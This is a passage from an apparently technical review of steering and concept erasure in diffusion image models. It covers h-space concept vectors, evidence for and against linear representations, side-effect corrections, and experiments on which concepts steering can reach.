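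Wang and colleagues then tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The first column below is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the erased concept when the prompt named it. The second is how well the model could still draw related concepts, with the original model at 100:

| Method | Erasure | Related concepts |
|---|---|---|
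| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST, which tunes only neurons linked to the concept | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| RECE, an extension of UCE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, which changes no weights | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO, built to resist rewording | 99.8 | 18.0 |

None of the 13 methods scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on related concepts. This is strong evidence of a trade-off among current methods, but a future method could do better than all of them, since we can't tell from the formula how close they are to the limit.

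The evidence that κ determines the size of the damage is weaker. For STEREO, the movement of related concepts is almost exactly proportional to κ, but four of the five targets are animals with nearly the same κ, so the pattern depends heavily on the fifth, castles. Five more targets, tested with four of the methods, covered the κ values in between. Damage again increased with κ, but preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. The estimates of κ also depend on the step at which the activations are recorded. For castles, κ is 0.27 halfway through generation and 0.77 at step 10 of 50, although the ranking of the concepts stays much the same.

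Erasure also degraded related concepts in newer models. On the diffusion transformer FLUX, ESD reduced their scores to between 35.6 and 40.5, while scores for unrelated concepts stayed above 95. The erased concepts were all everyday objects and animals, so the size of the effect for nudity, violence or artistic styles is unknown.

The bound also applies to methods that change activations instead of weights. Wang and colleagues didn't test concept vectors in h-space, but they measured κ in the U-Net's middle block, whose output is h. A vector that suppresses horses would probably affect donkeys as well. Adding the vector only when the prompt mentions a horse would leave most pictures of donkeys unaffected, but the method would then depend on the prompt's wording again.

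## What interpolation and composition show about linear structure

The rule h ← h + λc treats a concept as a direction in h-space, so increasing λ should make the concept stronger in the image. Li and colleagues support this idea by scaling a vector in small steps, adding vectors, and applying vectors to subjects not used to train them.

### Turning up the scale

In the interpolation test, Li and colleagues generate a picture without a vector, then repeat it with the vector added, raising λ in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8. The prompt and random seed stay the same, so any difference within a row of pictures comes from the vector. With the gender vectors and prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", the person gradually takes on the features of the chosen gender. They conclude from the smooth transition that the vector represents the concept and is roughly separate from other features of the picture.

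The only evidence is images. They were not scored for gender at each λ, so there is no response curve, and other changes in the images were not measured. The λ values shown also stay below 1, the value used in the bias and safety experiments.

In the appendix, they write that it is challenging to control a single attribute precisely with a linear vector, because generation involves many sequential operations. To keep the picture closer to the original, they average the steered and unsteered states during generation:

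x_t = ½·(x_t without the vector + x_t with the vector)

They don't specify whether both states come from the same previous x or from two separate runs. If they share the previous x, averaging them is the same as averaging their noise estimates, because each sampling step is linear in the noise estimate. For a small shift this gives

½·(ε_θ(h) + ε_θ(h + λc)) ≈ ε_θ(h) + (λ/2)·J·c

where J is again the Jacobian. In that case, averaging has about the same effect as halving λ. With two separate runs, it would pull the steered picture halfway back to the original at every step, which is a much stronger correction. Either way, pictures made with averaging can't show that the vector on its own leaves the rest of the image alone.

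### Five meanings of "linear"

This general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) summarises it for language models as the claim that each concept has a direction, and that the length of an activation's projection onto that direction gives the concept's strength. The same direction should work for both detecting and changing the concept.

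For concept vectors, this amounts to at least five claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| One direction works across images | The same c brings out the concept in a doctor and in a farmer |
| Strength grows with λ | Doubling λ doubles the change |
| Effects add | c_1 + c_2 produces both changes, each as large as it would be alone |
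| The negative vector removes the concept | h − λc weakens the concept as much as h + λc strengthens it |
| A linear readout detects the concept | Some weighted sum w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent |

The interpolation pictures bear mainly on the second claim, and they say little even about that one.

### Why a gradual change is weak evidence

Any smooth network responds almost linearly to a small enough shift. Adding λc to the h-space activation changes the noise estimate by about λ·J·c, where J is the Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to that activation. This holds for every vector c, including a random one, and doesn't depend on how the network stores concepts. The approximation error grows roughly with λ², so testing whether the response is linear beyond small shifts requires larger values of λ.

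Four or five pictures in a row are also too few to show the shape of the response. Suppose the strength of "female" is 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95 at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These values follow an S-shaped curve, with about half of the total change between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. A viewer would see a man, a slightly feminine man, a slightly masculine woman and a woman, and would probably call the transition gradual.

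Images can also change smoothly in a space where concept directions work badly. Haas and colleagues note that mixing the starting noise of two images in varying proportions gives pictures that change smoothly from one to the other. But in their comparison, looking for a smile direction worked much worse in the starting noise than in h-space.

A smooth path can also pass through activations or noise that the network handles poorly. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, describe this problem for straight lines between two noisy images. Two independent random noise vectors of equal length are nearly at right angles, so their average is only about 71% as long as either one. The network rarely receives noise that weak for the timestep, and the resulting pictures lose detail.

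A better test would generate several hundred pictures at each λ and record a classifier's "female" score for each one, along with its scores for features that should stay the same. Counting the pictures labeled "female" would not be enough. Pictures start at different distances from the classifier's threshold, so the share labeled "female" would follow an S-curve even if every picture's underlying score rose linearly with λ.

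### One direction for many images

The claim that one direction works across images has the best support. The gender vectors learned from "a person" worked well for most of the 36 professions but badly for seven.

Li and colleagues also tested larger changes of subject. They learned a vector for "running" from generated pictures of dogs and added it when generating images from prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The vector made cats, other animals and people run. They showed similar results for skateboarding, jumping and eating vectors, also learned from dogs. Plain Stable Diffusion failed to draw "an elephant wearing glasses", but adding a vector for "glasses" produced the right picture.

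A running person has a very different outline from a running dog, so the vector can't just be adding a memorized shape. This makes the test more informative than the interpolation pictures. However, the examples are reported without success rates, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it works. The elephant example is weaker evidence of transfer because the prompt already included glasses, and the vector only had to strengthen their effect on the image.

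Haas and colleagues tested on their face model whether almost any vector of the right length could produce meaningful changes. They compared the two strongest principal components in h-space with random directions scaled to the same length at each timestep. The principal components changed features such as pose and gender, while the random directions barely changed the face. At larger scales, the random directions quickly degraded the picture without producing a recognisable attribute.

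The Jacobian suggests why random directions do so little. Let σ_1, …, σ_N be its singular values, which measure how strongly the noise estimate responds along N perpendicular directions. For a random vector v of length 1, the average squared response is

E‖J·v‖² = (σ_1² + … + σ_N²)/N

The face model's h-space has N = 32,768 dimensions. If, for example, 100 directions had a response of 1 and the rest had none, a random vector would typically get a response of only √(100/32,768), or about 0.06. The response is this small because most of the vector's length is spread over thousands of directions that have little effect.

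This control shows that useful directions differ from random ones, which the interpolation test cannot show. The control doesn't show that concepts follow straight lines over long distances, since a curved path also has a direction at each point. Li and colleagues report no random control for their vectors in Stable Diffusion.

Park and colleagues studied how stable the important directions are. They first found the directions, for example 50 of them, along which h responds most to small changes in the noisy image x_t. Together these directions span a subspace of h-space. They then compared the subspaces from two timesteps, images or prompts using the distance

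D = √(θ_1² + θ_2² + …)

where the θs are the angles between the two subspaces. D is 0 if the subspaces are identical.

The subspaces were similar across timesteps for models trained on faces or flowers, but differed much more for a model trained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion's training data is also very varied, so it may resemble the ImageNet model more than the face model on which Kwon and colleagues found consistent directions.

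The subspaces of different images were most similar at the start of generation and diverged as it progressed. An edit found on one image therefore transferred well to others at timestep T but less well at 0.6T. In Stable Diffusion, similar prompts gave similar subspaces, and the differences between prompts were largest early in generation. This could be a problem for a fixed vector, which has to work for every prompt while the main content is forming.

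These measurements don't show that a fixed vector must fail. A subspace of 50 directions can rotate a lot while one useful direction within it stays nearly the same. Park and colleagues also study which changes in x_t affect h, whereas a concept vector depends on which changes in h affect the image. They assume that h-space is flat, citing Kwon and colleagues, so their work isn't independent evidence that it is.

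### Does strength grow with the scale?

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, provide some of the measurements missing from the interpolation test, though for a different kind of steering. They keep the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen and train a small add-on that changes activations in the middle and up-sampling blocks:

Δ = s·f(t)·(γ(v)⊙GN(h) + β(v))

Here s is the scale that the user sets, and v is a short code computed from the prompt. The add-on multiplies the normalised activations GN(h) by γ(v), element by element, and adds β(v). The factor f(t) makes the change weak in the early steps and stronger towards the end. A concept vector would be the special case with γ = 0, a constant β and f(t) = 1, applied only at the bottleneck.

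They trained the add-on separately for four artistic styles, including Art Nouveau and Japanese woodblock prints. At each scale, they used CLIP to measure how much closer the pictures came to the style and how similar they stayed to the unsteered pictures. For all four, every increase in scale brought the pictures closer to the style and made them less similar to the unsteered ones. The Spearman correlation with scale, which depends only on the order of the values, was therefore +1 for style and −1 for similarity.

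So they do measure monotonic control, but a perfect rank correlation doesn't mean that the response is a straight line. The S-shaped example above would also score +1. For Art Nouveau, the measured values curve upwards:

| Scale s | Gain in style | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.974 |
| 1.0 | 0.0240 | 0.931 |
| 1.5 | 0.0449 | 0.867 |

Going from 1.0 to 1.5 added almost twice as much style as going from 0.5 to 1.0. These are averages, so individual pictures may have changed more abruptly.

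Two further results are reasons for caution about fixed vectors. A single fixed direction extracted from the trained add-on produced only about 69% as much style change at the same similarity to the original, although a direction trained for this purpose might do better. When Wu and Summa removed the factor f(t), the response was no longer monotonic at high scales. Concept vectors have no such factor and act at full strength from the first step. The experiments cover only artistic style, and Wu and Summa don't claim that the smooth control extends to objects or other attributes.

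Scaling can fail in other systems. In the same comparison, low-rank weight changes of the kind used in Concept Sliders worked well at low strength, but past a certain strength the images moved away from the target style again. Park and colleagues also saw some edits change images abruptly in Stable Diffusion, though they were editing x_t rather than h.

The most direct evidence against straight lines comes from Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They studied FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, using attributes with five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five levels from the same starting noise and recorded what one block of the network added to the activations. The middle levels did not lie on the straight line between the two extremes.

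When Butt and colleagues steered along that line, the picture stayed near the starting level for a while and then jumped to the final one, much like the S-shaped curve. They therefore distinguish linearly identifiable concepts, which a direction can separate, from linearly traversable concepts, for which moving along a straight line passes through the natural intermediate states.

Their alternative is to learn a curve γ(z) through the five levels, along with a function e(x) that estimates where an activation x lies on it. To move a distance α along the curve, they add

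γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = a + z·w, the shift is α·w for every activation. Otherwise, the shift's direction changes along the curve. With the one-step version of FLUX.1, following the curve instead of a line improved FID from 47.9 to 28.6.

These results may not hold in h-space, because FLUX.1 has no bottleneck. The prompts may also have caused some of the curvature. For example, "middle-aged" might bring in different clothes or surroundings, which would move the activations off the line even if age itself followed it. A curved path matters more for age, or any other concept that a user wants to adjust by degrees, than for the gender vectors, which are only used to reach the end state.

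### Adding vectors together

If effects add, a vector for "female" should have the same effect with or without a vector for "old". Li and colleagues tested this on the 36 professions by adding one gender vector and one age vector at a time, such as "young" and "male". They had learned the vectors independently, without training them in combination. The average gender Δ was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the gender vectors alone.

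This is good evidence that the vectors remain usable in combination, but it's a weak test of whether their effects add exactly. For secretaries, Δ fell from 0.36 to 0.08, a change in the gender split from 68–32 to 54–46. If age and gender acted independently, adding age vectors should have left the gender split unchanged. The change was helpful here, but it suggests that the age vectors also affected gender.

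The average Δ could also hide side effects that cancel out. Suppose the "old" vector makes people look more masculine and the "young" vector makes them look more feminine, with these results:

| Combination | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Young and male | 90% |
| Young and female | 0% |
| Old and male | 100% |
| Old and female | 10% |

If each combination produces a quarter of the pictures, exactly half show men and Δ is 0, even though men make up 55% of the old people and 45% of the young ones. The published scores cover only gender. Reporting the gender split for each age would reveal this imbalance, as would checking whether the people have the intended age.

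There is also a mathematical reason to expect small shifts to add. The interaction between two vectors is

ε_θ(h + c_1 + c_2) − ε_θ(h + c_1) − ε_θ(h + c_2) + ε_θ(h)

This is zero if their effects on the noise estimate add exactly, and it is close to zero for any two short vectors in a smooth network. We need measurements to tell whether the effects still add at useful strengths. Image quality fell when Li and colleagues summed their safety vectors, which suggests a limit to how far the effects add.

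### When one vector changes several things

Haas and colleagues measured side effects in their face model. They took directions for smile, glasses, age, gender and hat, found by averaging labelled examples, and applied each one to 100 random faces, repeating the experiment ten times. They then used CLIP to measure how much each of the five attributes had changed.

They then extended their correction for two overlapping directions to several at once. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the directions of the other attributes, and let v_0 be the direction to clean up. The cleaned direction is

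v = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ]·v_0

where I is the identity matrix. The subtracted part is the projection of v_0 onto the space spanned by the other directions, so v is at right angles to all of them. Each cell below gives the change in the attribute before and after this correction:

| Direction applied | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
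| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Before the correction, the directions for smiles, glasses and hats each changed gender more than their own attribute. Afterwards, every direction had its largest effect on the intended attribute. Averaged over the table, side effects fell from 0.36 to 0.12, while intended effects fell only from 0.48 to 0.41.

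This simple linear correction removes most of the side effects, which is some support for linear structure. The need for this correction also shows why a smooth series of smiling faces can be misleading, since the gender of the faces may be changing just as smoothly.

The correction didn't always work. After it, the glasses direction affected hats more than before (0.36 against 0.14), and the age direction still affected glasses almost as much. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hat direction is (1, 0), but a shift v changes the hat score by g·v, where g = (1, 0.5). A glasses direction of (0.6, −0.8) then changes the hat score by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The correction removes the first coordinate of the glasses direction to put it at right angles to the hat direction. This leaves (0, −0.8), which changes the hat score by −0.4, twice the size of the original side effect.

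The general hypothesis allows for this. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains that the hypothesis only requires some way of measuring angles in which independent concepts are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product in h-space need not be the right one.

Some of the overlap comes from the training data. When Park and colleagues added a beard to a woman's face by editing x_t, the face became a man's, which they attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the training images. The vectors that Li and colleagues learned from CelebA also encoded the position of the face, for a similar reason.

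### Splitting a direction into smaller parts

*CASL* tries to reduce these side effects by breaking activations into simpler components. Its starting point is that the smile direction from the method of Kwon and colleagues also changes identity, hairstyle and gender as its scale goes from −2 to 2. The proposed explanation is that such a direction is a mixture of a few more basic ones:

Δh = β_1·b_1 + β_2·b_2 + …

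with most of the βs equal to zero. A small shift may keep the unwanted parts too weak to notice, while a large one makes them visible.

To find the parts, CASL uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. In the face model, the 512 numbers at each position of the bottleneck become 65,536. A second training stage uses 1,000 real images and CLIP to find which of these numbers matter for a named concept. With a single number z_i selected, the shift at each position is

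α·z_i·w_i

where w_i is a fixed direction and α the chosen strength. As with a concept slider, the direction stays the same but the amount depends on the input, in this case on how active z_i already is at that position.

The main measure is a precision ratio, which divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all the others. A separate face-recognition model measures how well the person's identity survives. On 32 face photographs per attribute, the results were:

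| Attribute | Precision, Kwon and colleagues | Precision, CASL | Identity, Kwon and colleagues | Identity, CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 4.47 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 2.16 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Blond hair | 1.17 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

CASL has higher precision in every comparison, but with only 32 pictures, the difference is clearly larger than chance only for smiling. The identity scores differ more, though part of CASL's advantage there may come from a gentler intervention, because it shifts the activations only once during generation, while the older method shifts them at many steps.

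With one component, precision stayed about the same as the strength increased, so the side effects grew only in proportion to the intended change, but with several components, precision for smiling fell. These results support the idea that some entangled directions contain cleaner ones. They come from models that generate faces, dogs and churches without text prompts, so they don't show how well the method would separate the gender and race vectors of Stable Diffusion.

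### Subtracting a vector

Evidence is mixed on whether subtracting a concept's vector removes the concept. Reversing a smile shift worked on faces, but subtracting the "sexual" vector worked less well than adding a vector learned for the opposite concept.

The opposite of a concept also isn't always clear. A neutral face lies between a smile and a frown, so subtracting too much "smile" goes past neutral. "Running" has no single opposite, since an animal that isn't running could be standing, lying down or swimming.

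Removing a concept completely also takes a different amount in each picture. If u is a direction of length 1 and u·h measures the strength of the concept, the exact correction would be

h ← h − (u·h)·u

This removes a lot where the concept is strong and nothing where it is absent. Subtracting a fixed λc removes the same amount in both cases, even if the concept is represented by a straight line.

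### Reading a concept from the activations

Fairly good evidence supports linear readouts. Butt and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple linear probes recovered depth and the separation of figure from background well before denoising had finished. In h-space, Zeng and colleagues measured each profession's gender lean by comparing its activations with those for its male and female versions. The lean measured with "male" and "female" correlated at 0.92 with the lean measured with "man" and "woman", at 0.84 with pronouns, and at 0.85 with first names such as "Sarah" and "John". Gender is therefore represented similarly in h-space under different wordings, though this comparison doesn't test whether a readout can classify individual pictures.

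*CASL* includes a test of that kind, in which linear classifiers learned to recognise an attribute from selected components of the sparse autoencoder. They were trained on 1,000 face photographs with the attribute and 1,000 without it. On held-out photographs, a single component gave an accuracy between 66% and 76%, where chance is 50%. Sixteen components gave 99% for smiling, 94% for blond hair and 82% for a big nose. The information is clearly present but spread over several components. However, the classifiers take their input from the autoencoder, which sets negative values to zero, so this is not strictly a linear readout of h.

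A linear rule needs to be tested on pictures outside its training set, because with 81,920 numbers per activation, as in Stable Diffusion, it can almost always split 2,000 training pictures into any two groups, even random ones.

A good readout also doesn't guarantee control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) makes this point for language models, where a linear probe can separate two kinds of behaviour perfectly and steering can still fail. One reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the activations need to move. Suppose two groups of activations differ on average by d, and both vary around their averages with covariance Σ. If the variation is normally distributed, the best linear readout is

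w = Σ⁻¹·d

Let d = (1, 0.1), with within-group variances of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. Then w = (1, 10). The groups differ ten times more in the first coordinate, but the readout weights the second ten times more heavily because its variance is so low. Adding w to the activations would mostly change the second coordinate, which may have little effect on the picture. Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training each vector through the noise estimate, so that its effect on the image determines the final vector.

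## Which concepts a bottleneck vector can reach

Li and colleagues' "female" vector worked for doctors but mostly failed for construction workers. The reason is hard to find in Stable Diffusion because nobody knows exactly how often each concept appears in its training data, or which other concepts appear with it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues therefore trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures whose contents they controlled. They could make a concept rare, leave it out of the captions or tie it to another concept, and then test whether prompts and vectors could still produce it.

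Reachability here is the share of a method's pictures that contain every concept in a target combination. It depends on the method as well as the model, so a vector may reach a combination that prompts can't. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes what a model can produce from what a user can get it to produce.

### Two shapes on a black background

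Each picture is 64×64 pixels and shows two shapes, one partly behind the other. Each shape is a red, green or blue circle, triangle or square, and the two are never the same colour. Every caption follows the pattern "a red triangle behind a green square", so four concepts describe a picture: back colour, back shape, front colour and front shape. Six colour pairs and nine shape pairs make 54 combinations, with 1,000 pictures of each.

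The U-Net has 3.7 million parameters, less than half a percent as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4. A pretrained text encoder turns each caption into ten vectors of 512 numbers.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then froze the network and learned vectors with the training objective of Li and colleagues, starting from zero and training for 5,000 steps. They tried vectors in h-space and in what they call prompt space. An h-space vector has 128×8×8 = 8,192 numbers. A prompt-space vector has 10×512 = 5,120 numbers and shifts the encoded prompt before the network uses it. Each vector represents a whole combination of concepts.

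Three classifiers judged the results, one each for the back shape, the front shape and the pair of colours. They were right 96.63% of the time on 5,400 human-labelled pictures. Each test used 100 pictures from each of four models trained with different random seeds. If the true reachability is 0.5, chance variation between pictures alone gives a standard error of about 0.025, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

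### Changing one concept or four

In this test, the vectors had to steer from the prompt "a green triangle behind a red triangle" to targets that differed from it in up to four concepts. With balanced training data, prompting for the target and steering in prompt space both had accuracies above 0.9. In h-space, accuracy fell as more concepts had to change. The h-space results appear only as charts, so the trends are clearer than the exact values.

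H-space vectors reached targets with two identical shapes more often than other targets with the same number of changes. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the dataset because the pattern appeared in all their models. But the models also share an architecture, which could explain the pattern equally well. A bottleneck vector is the same for every picture, while the positions of the shapes vary. Turning both triangles into squares takes the same change wherever a triangle is, but changing only the back one requires the network to distinguish the two triangles.

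Longer h-space vectors tended to work less well. Length predicted accuracy better than final training loss did, and some vectors with a high loss worked well. Prompt-space vectors showed no such pattern. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that reachable concepts lie close together in h-space. This fits the idea that a constant shift works best when it is small, though a vector could also become long because the optimiser kept updating it without finding a good solution.

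This test is harder than the usual task for a concept vector. A prompt for a doctor doesn't specify gender, so a "female" vector only has to add one concept. Here the starting prompt specifies the wrong colours and shapes, and the vector has to override them. The decline is therefore better evidence about large edits than about the gender vectors.

### Why the prompt embedding does better

Part of the answer is simple arithmetic. Let E(y) be the encoded form of prompt y. To get from a starting prompt y_s to a target prompt y_e, the prompt-space vector could simply be

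v_p = E(y_e) − E(y_s)

Adding the vector E(y_e) − E(y_s) to E(y_s) gives exactly E(y_e), so the network behaves as if it had been given the target prompt. A good prompt-space vector therefore exists whenever prompting works, and training only has to find one, but there is no guarantee that a good vector exists in h-space.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest three other possible reasons. The encoded prompt is the same at every timestep, whereas h changes as the picture forms. The two spaces also have different dimensions, and they may differ in how well they separate concepts.

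The problem may come from a difference in how concepts are separated. The encoded prompt has separate places for the words about the back shape and the front shape, while each cell of the bottleneck grid may contain either shape or both. The size of the vectors is probably not the cause, since the h-space vector has 60% more numbers.

The timestep explanation becomes stronger when we look at how text enters this network. The paper mentions cross-attention layers only in the middle block. If there are no others, the prompt can affect a denoising step only through h, and so can a prompt-space vector:

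h(x_t, t, E(y_s) + v_p) = h(x_t, t, E(y_s)) + Δ(x_t, t)

The constant vector v_p can cause a different shift Δ in h at every timestep and for every picture, whereas an h-space vector applies the same shift throughout. On this reading, suitable shifts in h-space exist for nearly all the targets, and the problem is that no single shift works across all timesteps and pictures. Learning a separate h-space vector for each part of the denoising process would test this, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

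Where the edit is made also matters, at least in other networks. Wang and colleagues, who learn directions from labelled photographs, compared steering at three blocks of a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10. Steering produced the intended class in 47.4% of pictures at the bottleneck, 97.9% at a block before it and 95.4% at a block after it. They note that their bottleneck has only a 4×4 grid and that skip connections can dilute the edit. The network for coloured shapes has an 8×8 grid, and prompts control it well despite its skip connections, so dilution is unlikely to be the main problem there.

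### Rare concepts

In the balanced data, a third of the pictures have a red shape at the back. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues chose "a red triangle behind a green square" as the target and gradually removed pictures with a red back shape, adding others to keep the total near 54,000. They repeated this for the other three concepts in the target.

Reachability fell slowly at first, then sharply once fewer than about 1% of the pictures contained the concept. That threshold is 540 pictures, or 30 for each of the 18 combinations with a red back shape if they are spread evenly. Below it, steering generally declined less than prompting. These tests used the target's own description as the starting prompt, the condition in which h-space vectors work best. The vectors' accuracy varied much more with other starting prompts.

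The 1% figure can't apply directly to large image models. Stable Diffusion learned from a dataset with roughly two billion English captions. One percent of that is 20 million, and the model can draw many things that appear far less often. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates that three text-to-image models begin to imitate a person's face or an artist's style after 200 to 600 training images. The number of examples may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset, but the shapes experiment can't separate the two because it kept the size of the dataset constant.

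Vectors can also help with rare combinations of common concepts. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA. Wang and colleagues combined separately learned directions for "male" and "blond" and got blond men in 68.4% of pictures. When the target was men who weren't blond, the success rate was 98.4%.

### Combinations the model never saw

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also removed some concepts from a position completely, for instance by training a model on images in which only front shapes were red. Prompts then failed to produce the target, but steering sometimes succeeded. When the missing concept was a square at the front, prompt-space vectors reached the target more than half the time, even though the training images showed only partly covered squares and the model had to draw a complete one. In other cases, every method had a success rate close to zero.

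*Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also finds that image models have trouble following prompts that put a familiar object in a role it never had in their training data.

Removing one of the 54 combinations from training did little harm. In three such tests, prompting still worked well, prompt-space steering worked about as well, and the results of h-space steering varied with the starting prompt. The model had seen every concept in its position many times and only had to combine them. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that the number of different combinations in training matters more for this ability than the number of pictures. In these tests, the model had seen the other 53 combinations.

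Steering may reveal something the model could already do, or the vector may add new information. Comparing it with prompting isn't quite fair, because the vector is trained on pictures of the target that the model never saw. The frozen network still generates the image, but the vector's thousands of adjustable parameters can hold a lot of information about those pictures.

An earlier experiment avoids this problem. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. They strengthened "blue" and weakened "large" in the encoded instructions, without using pictures of small blue circles. This worked in all five training runs after about 6,000 steps, while ordinary instructions needed about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in others. With photographs of faces, ordinary instructions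 never produced women wearing hats within two million steps, but shifting the encoded instructions in the same way did. So models can have abilities that prompts don't bring out, although these shifts acted on the encoded instructions and not on the bottleneck.

If no prompt produces a concept, the training images have to come from another source, and the vector could encode their framing, as happened with CelebA.

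### Captions that leave things out

In another set of experiments, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues kept the pictures the same but made the captions less detailed. "A red triangle behind a green square" might become "a triangle behind a green square", or just "a square". After training, they tried to reach ten complete combinations by prompting and by steering.

Both kinds of vector did better than prompts, and prompt-space vectors did best. But average accuracy fell quickly as the captions lost detail, to below 0.30 when they mentioned fewer than two of the four concepts. The models usually got the mentioned concepts right. With prompts, they got unmentioned concepts right about as often as by guessing, and steering helped only modestly.

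To judge these accuracies, it helps to know how often a model would hit the target if it drew the mentioned concepts correctly and guessed the rest:

| Concepts missing from the captions | Example caption | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Back colour | a triangle behind a green square | 1/2 |
| Back shape | a red shape behind a green square | 1/3 |
| Back colour and shape | a green square | 1/6 |
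| All except front shape | a square | 1/18 |
| All four | (empty) | 1/54 |

An accuracy of 0.20 would therefore be poor for a model whose captions lack only the back colour, but well above chance for one whose captions mention only the front shape.

Captions can affect a vector that doesn't use words, plausibly because a network trained on captions learns to control the properties they mention through the layers where text enters. If no caption mentions the back colour, the network can infer it only from the noisy picture, which also reaches the up-sampling blocks through skip connections. Training may then do little to make that colour easy to change in h-space.

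Leaving a concept out of only some captions does less damage. Park, Okawa and colleagues hid the word "red" in half of the captions for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. Ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs, but prompts that exaggerated the colour worked in all five. The problem also occurs outside U-Nets. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer fails on several unseen combinations when training sometimes drops the labels.

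### Two concepts that always come together

To imitate a biased dataset, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made every blue shape at the back a circle and every circle at the back blue, which left 30 of the 54 combinations. They then tried to separate the two concepts by producing blue triangles or squares and red or green circles at the back.

Prompts did badly, probably because either word alone was enough to predict both properties during training. Steering separated the concepts moderately well, especially in prompt space, where the choice of starting prompt made little difference. Vectors in h-space again worked best when the starting prompt already described the target.

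Adding some blue triangles and squares to the training data quickly made blue shapes other than circles easier to reach. It also tended to help with red and green circles, even though the training data still had none at the back. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model learns the concept of a circle partly by learning what isn't one. Once blue shapes are not all circles, "blue" no longer implies a circle, so training more strongly favours treating colour and shape separately. A second test, which tied red to triangles at the front, gave similar but less consistent results.

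A developer could use this to reduce a bias by adding examples of only one of the missing combinations. In the shapes experiment, though, the benefit to the other missing combinations was smaller and less regular than the benefit to the one added.

### Faces and Stable Diffusion

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the main tests on 16,000 photographs from CelebA, 4,000 for each combination of man or woman and hat or no hat. With balanced data, h-space vectors again did worse when both concepts had to change than when only one did. The reachability of men wearing hats again dropped sharply when hats appeared in fewer than about 1% of the photographs.

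Here 1% means 160 photographs, compared with 540 pictures of shapes. The models went through the photographs 400 times and the shapes only 70 times, so at the threshold they had processed fairly similar numbers of examples, about 64,000 with hats and 38,000 with the rare shape or colour. The difference between 160 and 540 therefore may not mean that the share matters.

When the captions left out gender or hats, accuracy was about 50%, and when they left out both it was about 25%, so steering did little better than guessing. The vectors may have had too little training. The paper reports 11 training steps, and if each is a single update at the stated learning rate of 0.02, each number in a vector could move only about 0.2 from zero.

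In the test that tied men to hats, adding men without hats made both missing combinations easier to reach. But for this test and the one with rare hats, the charts show only the better of the two steering methods at each point, so they don't show how well h-space vectors did on their own.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used only prompt-space vectors, so they provide no direct evidence about that model's bottleneck. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues learned each vector from 200 example pictures and compared 50 generated pictures with and without it, but they report no success rates.

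Steering worked well for beakers, which Stable Diffusion often fails to draw even though about 52,000 captions in its training data contain the word. It worked less well for people walking left. More than 3.4 million captions contain "walking", but only 431 contain "walking left". The vector turned some people left and others right, although everyone in the example pictures was walking left. The vector for a black-and-white rainbow sometimes produced a grey arc, but in other pictures it removed the rainbow, turned it into something like wood grain or left it in full colour.

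## Steering models that have no bottleneck

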